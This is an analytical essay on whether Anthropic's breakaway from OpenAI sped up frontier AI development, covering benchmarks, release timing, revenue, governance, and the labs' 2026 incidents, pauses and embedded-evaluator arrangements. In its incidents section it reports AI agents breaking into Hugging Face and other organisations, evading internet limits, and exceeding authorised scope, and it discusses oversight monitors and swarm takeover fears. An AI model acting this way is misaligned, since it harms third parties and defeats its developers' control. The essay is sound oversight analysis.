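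The rumour brought the chatbot boom forward by at most about three and a half months, if OpenAI would otherwise have introduced its chatbot with GPT-4 and GPT-4's release date did not change. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, but they would presumably have reacted similarly to GPT-4 the following spring.

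### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

In April 2023 TechCrunch published extracts from Anthropic's fundraising documents. The company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time. It predicted that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

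The report comes from one outlet with leaked documents, but it quotes them directly, so there is little reason to doubt the wording. Whether Anthropic's leaders believed the forecast is harder to say, because a company seeking $5 billion has a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm of falling behind. Their sincerity hardly matters for racing pressure, since Anthropic was telling investors either way that the winners would keep their lead permanently.

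The forecast was about models that come after 2026, so it could still prove right, but so far the leaders have not pulled away. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Mowshowitz noted that by the day of Anthropic's listing, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind and Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Neon was four behind. The documents also included an estimate that Claude-Next would take about 10²⁵ operations to train. Thinking Machines used about that many to train Inkling, which is not a leading model.

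### Whether Claude 3 broke a promise

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and published a table showing that its largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most tests. This surprised several people who followed the company, because they thought it had committed not to do this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Dario Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only the second-best, waiting for somebody else to go first.

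These are recollections of private conversations, and nobody has produced a written promise. *Core Views* stated only that Anthropic did not want to speed up capabilities progress and so generally did not publish capabilities research. The Responsible Scaling Policy had no rule against releasing the strongest model. But two people who spoke separately to Amodei remembered much the same thing, and their accounts match what the company did with the first Claude, so Anthropic probably had an informal policy of this kind in 2022.

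It is less clear that Claude 3 broke the unwritten understanding. GPT-4 was a year old by then, and Anthropic acknowledged in a note under its table that others had reported higher scores for a newer version. The word "meaningfully" is also open to interpretation. The question mattered much less in practice after that June, when Anthropic advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as better than its competitors' models. Because the understanding was never written down, it could lapse without an announcement, and investors or employees who relied on it had no way to enforce it.

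By 2026 Anthropic's position was nearly the opposite. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sets a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, beside Amodei's reply. Calvin cited a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei answered with choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and filtering questions about biology very strictly. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive. The two lists don't contradict each other, because a company can pay for precautions and add to racing pressure in the same year.

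### How far Anthropic's models raised the frontier

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses to compare models over time. It allows a simple test of the direct effect. The calculation is not Epoch's, and goes as follows:

1. Take every model released after GPT-4 that had the highest score on the index when it came out. Epoch's tables up to September 2026 contain 25, of which five are Anthropic's.
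2. Delete Anthropic's models and find the best one left on each date.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.

Without Anthropic's models, the best score would have been the same whenever another company held the record. When Anthropic held it, the best score would usually have been about one point lower for a few weeks at a time, until another company caught up. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals roughly 26 days of progress.

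The largest gap opened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It closed almost at once, as OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. The scores in the first two rows below come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An earlier edition of Epoch's tables showed a gap of three points instead of two.

| Period and measure | Best model | Best without Anthropic | Difference |
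|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 September 2026, whole index | Claude Fable 5.1: 164 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 162 | 2 |
| From 3 September, whole index | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | 0 |
| From 3 September, software engineering only | Claude Fable 5.1: 167 | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Up to 3 |
| 19 November, Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 | Up to 3 |

The last two rows give upper limits because a model from a third company may have scored higher than OpenAI's. The last row also uses a different scale, so its three points are not equivalent to three points on Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later in November and, according to Mowshowitz, matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, so any lead Fable 5.2 gained there lasted less than three weeks.

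The software row is the most awkward for Anthropic, which kept its lead in programming after Astra's release. Labs use AI programmers to build the next generation of AI, so a few extra points in programming may speed up the field more than the same number in mathematics, where Astra set the record.

A gap of one point on the index may also be noise. Scores from different editions are not strictly comparable, because Epoch has since changed its method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). High scores do not guarantee useful work. Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

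A bigger weakness is that deleting Anthropic's models doesn't show what would have happened if the company had never been founded. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have produced something like GPT-4 sooner. Other labs would have bought the chips that Anthropic bought and served some of its customers. The calculation may therefore exaggerate the direct effect, which was already small. But OpenAI and Google achieved their scores with Anthropic close behind them. If that competition made them work faster, their scores would have been lower without it, and the calculation does not capture this.

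### Did rivals hurry in response?

Release dates can show labs responding to competitors. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to announce at 10 a.m. and that Anthropic then moved its announcement 15 minutes earlier. Anthropic was clearly reacting to a competitor, but a 15-minute change does not reduce safety testing.

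It was at least the third such coincidence. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on the day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and on 5 August 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.1 on the same day as a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. If each company announced eight notable models a year, always on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, they would share a date by chance about 0.4 times a year (8 × 8 ÷ 156), or 1.5 times between March 2023 and November 2026. The chance of three or more coincidences in that period would be about one in five. Eight is a guess, but with any plausible number the pattern is too weak to prove much.

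Labs may deliberately time a release to follow a rival's without rushing the model. A company may have finished its model weeks earlier and saved the announcement for the day when it would do a rival most damage. Training and testing take months, so a lab usually cannot produce a new model in response to one released two days earlier. When Claude Fable 5.2 followed Google's Gemini 4 models, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* called it a "resounding response", but also reported that outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, had tested it before release. Better evidence of racing would be a changed launch date or a test cut short, together with a message explaining why.

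There are a few cases of that kind, and the competitor was often Google. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference, and staff told reporters that they had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition in general. OpenAI would have competed with Google even without Anthropic, so these cases show that labs face pressure to race, but not how much of that pressure comes from breakaway labs.

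Rivals do copy Anthropic's products quickly, which is a more direct sign of its influence on the pace of the field. Here is how long two competitors took to follow Claude Code (its command-line coding tool) and the RSP with their own versions.

| Follower | Days after Claude Code | Days after the RSP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 51 (Codex CLI, April 2025) | 90 (Preparedness Framework, December 2023) |
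| Google | 121 (Gemini CLI, June 2025) | 241 (Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024) |

Both companies took about twice as long over the policy. Two pairs of dates are weak evidence, and both companies already had models that could write code, just as they already had safety researchers. Still, a careful lab's example would be dangerous if rivals regularly copied its products faster than its safety policies.

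### Revenue

Anthropic's sales have grown faster than almost anyone forecast. They were $4.6 billion in 2025, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. In the first half of 2026 they were $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the company's prospectus, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Third-quarter sales were $16.96 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined, according to company figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

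These numbers are fairly reliable, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued. OpenAI's are less reliable because they come from unnamed sources. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which a single source said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already put it near $70 billion in September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so its annualised revenue is now about the same as OpenAI's or somewhat higher, depending on which report is right.

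Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, and some would have bought nothing. Only sales to the second group add to the size of the industry, and no data separate the two. Price cuts are easier to see. OpenAI lowered the price of its cheaper models and told investors that it might do so again, while Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 below Fable 5.1. Lower prices help buyers but leave each lab with less money for work that brings in no revenue, which usually includes safety testing.

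Anthropic is more vulnerable because it depends on a few buyers. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, newmoney reports. If two or three of them switched to a stronger model from OpenAI, the loss would show in the next quarterly results.

Anthropic also has large bills to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Up to $120.5 billion of that is for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and also a breakaway lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once all the capacity is running, the SpaceXAI payments will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $4.3 billion over a six-week pause in training like the one Anthropic announced in November. Anthropic could use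 the idle chips to serve customers, so it would not lose all of that. But paying for contracts of this size depends on growth, so a long pause would be much harder to afford than in 2023, when Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could pause.

Anthropic is not short of money at present. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before it went public. He explains that its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose, and that its cash flow was positive. Anthropic can therefore afford restraint, at least for a while, if its managers want it.

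### What the prospectus says about rivals

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI worried about the speed of AI development, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company intends to admit embedded evaluators whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads its central business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to automate AI development. He says the company tells shareholders that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this.

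CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so people with no stake in the company would bear the remaining losses, and the share price will not fully reflect that danger.

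Lawyers use the risk section of a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it disclosed. Anthropic's warnings about extinction are therefore weaker evidence of conscience than they seem. The business plan is more informative, because Anthropic was under no legal pressure to present automated research as essential.

Newmoney reports that Anthropic's founders describe its mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff, and warn that competitive pressure, departures or rapid growth could pull the company away from that mission and damage its culture. Anthropic's critics raise similar concerns. If recruits choose employers for their mission, managers have a selfish reason to stay careful.

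### Shareholders' claims

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty does not set how much weight each gets. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so the people the company promises to benefit cannot sue on their own behalf.

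The voting rules do more to protect managers from the stock market.

- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust**, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board.
- **The seven founders** jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- **Other shareholders** divide what is left. Even if they all voted together, they could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes.

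The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes this as insulation from investor pressure. That should help if Anthropic ever wants to delay a profitable model, but it would equally protect a decision to race. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and he thinks the trust looks suited to good governance but not to AI safety. The check on Anthropic therefore depends mostly on the seven founders, who together own about 10 per cent of the company, and on employees who also hold shares. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the newspaper that the real test will come when the public benefit conflicts with profit, perhaps because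 Chinese competitors offer models with fewer guardrails.

### The listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the first frontier AI company to do so. It and some existing owners sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range they had first proposed (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

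About 956 million of the shares were new, so roughly $79 billion went to Anthropic itself. A group of technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Together that is about 850 times the $124 million the founders started with in 2021.

Jaan Tallinn's argument that others would have funded Anthropic if worried investors had not suggests that much of this money would have gone to some AI lab anyway. That is plausible for Google and Microsoft, which have been investing in AI for years, but less so for index funds, which buy whatever their index contains. The analytics firm Intropic expects these funds to buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year, Khaleej Times reports. They had no frontier lab of this kind to buy before the listing, so at least part of the money is new to the AI race.

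Two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure commitments from investors ahead of Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers, and it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, not counting the new investment. OpenAI declined to comment. If the sources are right, this is one of the few documented cases since 2022 of a parent lab hurrying because of its offshoot, though it was hurrying to raise money rather than to release a model.

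## How the labs behaved in the incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Each company had to decide how much to admit, how much work to stop and which models to hold back. Because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the two companies' responses are a better test of the founders' claims than anything either company wrote beforehand.

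### Attacks on outside systems

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

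On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests, in cases dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of the tests (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In one case, a faulty setting in an outside firm's test environment allowed internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a test. ITPro writes that the Hugging Face revelations set off a wave of such admissions, so Anthropic may have come forward partly because of what had happened at OpenAI.

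| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Models broke into three outside organisations during security tests | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test |
| How they came to light | Anthropic announced them | Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI traced it to its agents |
| Days until disclosure | At least 91 from the earliest case | 5 from the start of the attack, through Hugging Face; 46 until OpenAI's full report |
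| Who investigated | Anthropic; the AI Security Institute reported a separate case | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| Work paused | Outside cyber tests and riskier training, for several weeks; early training of the next model, for at least six weeks | Some training, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August; from late September, training and tool use with the most capable models, with no fixed end |
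| Changed or withheld | Staff moved to security work; general release of new frontier models on hold | Stricter reviews before internal use; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |

Anthropic took three months to disclose its earliest case, while OpenAI took five days. OpenAI deserves little credit for its speed, because the victim reported the attack. Anthropic may not have noticed its own cases for much of those three months. If so, much of the delay came from a failure of monitoring, not a decision to keep quiet.

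OpenAI also allowed more outside scrutiny at first, and METR and Redwood published their own findings on 26 August. But it later fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that the stated reason was improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees may now be more hesitant to help outside investigators.

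Dario Amodei has called Anthropic's incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. He has an interest in saying so, but the attack, in which hundreds of agents acted together, does look more alarming than Anthropic's separate break-ins. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations yet, and the count covers OpenAI but not Anthropic.

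OpenAI's pauses were broader. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company did no training aimed at deployment for two weeks and paused its largest run for longer. In September another agent got around limits on internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then stopped other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents in which agents had probed American government sites.

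Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped work altogether. Anthropic described its partial halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It moved whole teams to security, and Axios reports that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work. This rule is sensible because it makes the length of the interruption depend on results. OpenAI's list of pauses was longer, but OpenAI also had more to fix, so this does not show that it was more careful than Anthropic.

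### Models that the companies held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. It shelved the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope its testers had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the report is right, the parent lab stopped a launch because of a bad test result, which is what the early pause commitments were supposed to ensure. It did so a year after loosening its written promises.

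The setback to OpenAI was limited. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went at most two months without the newer model it had hoped to sell. Mowshowitz found the replacement cleverer but less useful in many ways.

Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that the delay had used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders cannot verify the size of that lead, but customers could see that they did not have the model. In the autumn, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Delaying internal use may slow the field more than delaying release, because Anthropic uses its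 strongest models to develop their successors.

Anthropic kept selling other new models in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for slower progress, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's stock market listing.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Amodei published that call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for it. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

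He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Researchers can now learn from current models how things go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports slowing down now better than it defends Anthropic's earlier pace. If the extra time is valuable, anything that sped up the field in earlier years left less of it.

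The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
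3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Anthropic took 33 days to announce its arrangement, and OpenAI took 65. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR as the first team with employee-like access, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives most of the terms below. The terms for OpenAI come from Mowshowitz's account and the company's description.

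| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; SecureBio and Accenture in narrower roles | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Continuing, under the September pledge | Pilot projects, including six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data, test results, monitoring records and staff, according to the project |
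| Checks on whether the company follows its own safety rules | METR may report on the company's practices | None of the four projects covers this |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Apollo publishes two reports, subject to redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's evaluators have useful work to do. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and assess whether safeguards would catch them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI agreed to something narrower. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It is also an awkward choice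 as an independent check because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they may talk to. Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Balesni has a grievance against his former employer, but the published terms support his criticism.

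Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised, and it came a month earlier. Mowshowitz argues that it still falls short of full employee access because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because its evaluators may also work for competitors. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs approval before it can publish. CNA relays a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, before Anthropic became more flexible.

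Six people may be too few. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

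METR's team at Anthropic is also cut off from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This protects secrets, but rivals would have no independent confirmation of a pause until METR published.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

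METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its main evidence was an internal version of Epoch AI's index, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores had understated Anthropic's progress. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

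Anthropic kept accelerating while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in September or October. In his essay, Amodei openly cited this acceleration as a reason for his call.

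Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but thought they were right. The redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

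Two weeks before the listing, METR published a conclusion that was inconvenient for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that, from her reading of the report and the RSP, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Without outside review, a lab could have put off this argument for months.

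### What Anthropic did on its own

In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. By November, it was accepting a short delay on its own. Amodei explained why and set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Amodei wants a federal law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. States could set stricter rules, and a company that complied with the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A company that wanted a weak national law to replace stricter state ones would not ask for this. Amodei also admits that a race to the top works best for the leading company, while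 "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off.

The six-week delay moved the early training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Staff used the time to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and they fixed more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

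Anthropic's six-week delay is less substantial beside METR's estimate. Six weeks are 11.5 per cent of a year, so if Anthropic made no progress during the delay and improved at 1.9 times its old rate for the rest of the year, it would still average about 1.7 times the old rate. Other research continues during the delay, so the actual slowdown is smaller.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. It argues that the company did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous, but adds that nobody outside the company can verify the original schedule. METR's team could settle this by confirming the dates. The rise in Anthropic's shares that day is hard to interpret, because index funds had to buy them at the close.

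The company's other new rule is a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei recommends that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

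Even those totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The company also decides which research counts as safety work. An AI that finds bugs in training code, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable. The rule is still useful as an experiment, because it will show what a company loses by waiting and whether evaluators can check the wait. Legislators would want to know both before imposing a longer one.

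### OpenAI's measure of progress

In late November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, asked other labs to do the same and suggested using the figures to pace progress. A base model has finished its early training on large amounts of text but not the later training that turns it into a product.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If it gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. A better model gives the correct word a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. Labs could agree to limit how fast perplexity falls, and they would then treat a sudden drop as a warning that one of them had pulled ahead.

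Perplexity is hard to compare between labs unless they all test on the same text, divide it into words or fragments in the same way, and have not trained on it. The measure also leaves out later training, so a company could keep the perplexity of its base models steady and still make its agents much more capable through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

Publishing the figures still has a drawback, because rivals can use them to see how fast OpenAI is moving. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. OpenAI, the parent lab, went first here, so if Anthropic publishes comparable figures, it will be following the lab it broke away from.

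### Why OpenAI matched the pledge

Altman answered Amodei within a day and promised the same thing, but Amodei's example may not have been the only reason. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman also said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Axios had reported on 1 September that the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it.

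OpenAI had also tried embedded evaluation before Amodei proposed it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. They found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents, which the company says it has fixed. Staff escorted the researchers on site, and the public saw only a summary of their 61-page report. METR began its study at Anthropic the day after this pilot ended. As with frontier safety policies, both labs were working with METR before either could have copied the other, so METR deserves some of the credit that would go to Anthropic under the race-to-the-top explanation.

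Public alarm after the Hugging Face attack gave both companies a reason to act, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons. If we take him at his word, an accident at the parent lab led the breakaway lab to make a promise, which the parent then matched. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes a more cynical reading, that the essay was marketing ahead of the listing. Amodei may have had both motives.

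Employees were also putting pressure on the labs. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, describes widespread concern among staff at both companies that releasing internal models or training stronger ones might not be safe. But if OpenAI had been acting mainly to satisfy worried staff, it would probably have given its evaluators more access. It also fired three safety researchers, which did nothing to reassure the remaining staff.

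Expected regulation explains OpenAI's November arrangement better than it explains Altman's promise. He made the promise 17 days before the White House Accord, in which the leading companies agreed to outside assessments, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it cited the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. California sued the company the same week. Anthropic's example probably explains how quickly Altman made the promise and how he worded it, while OpenAI seems to have based what it delivered on its weaker commitment to the government.
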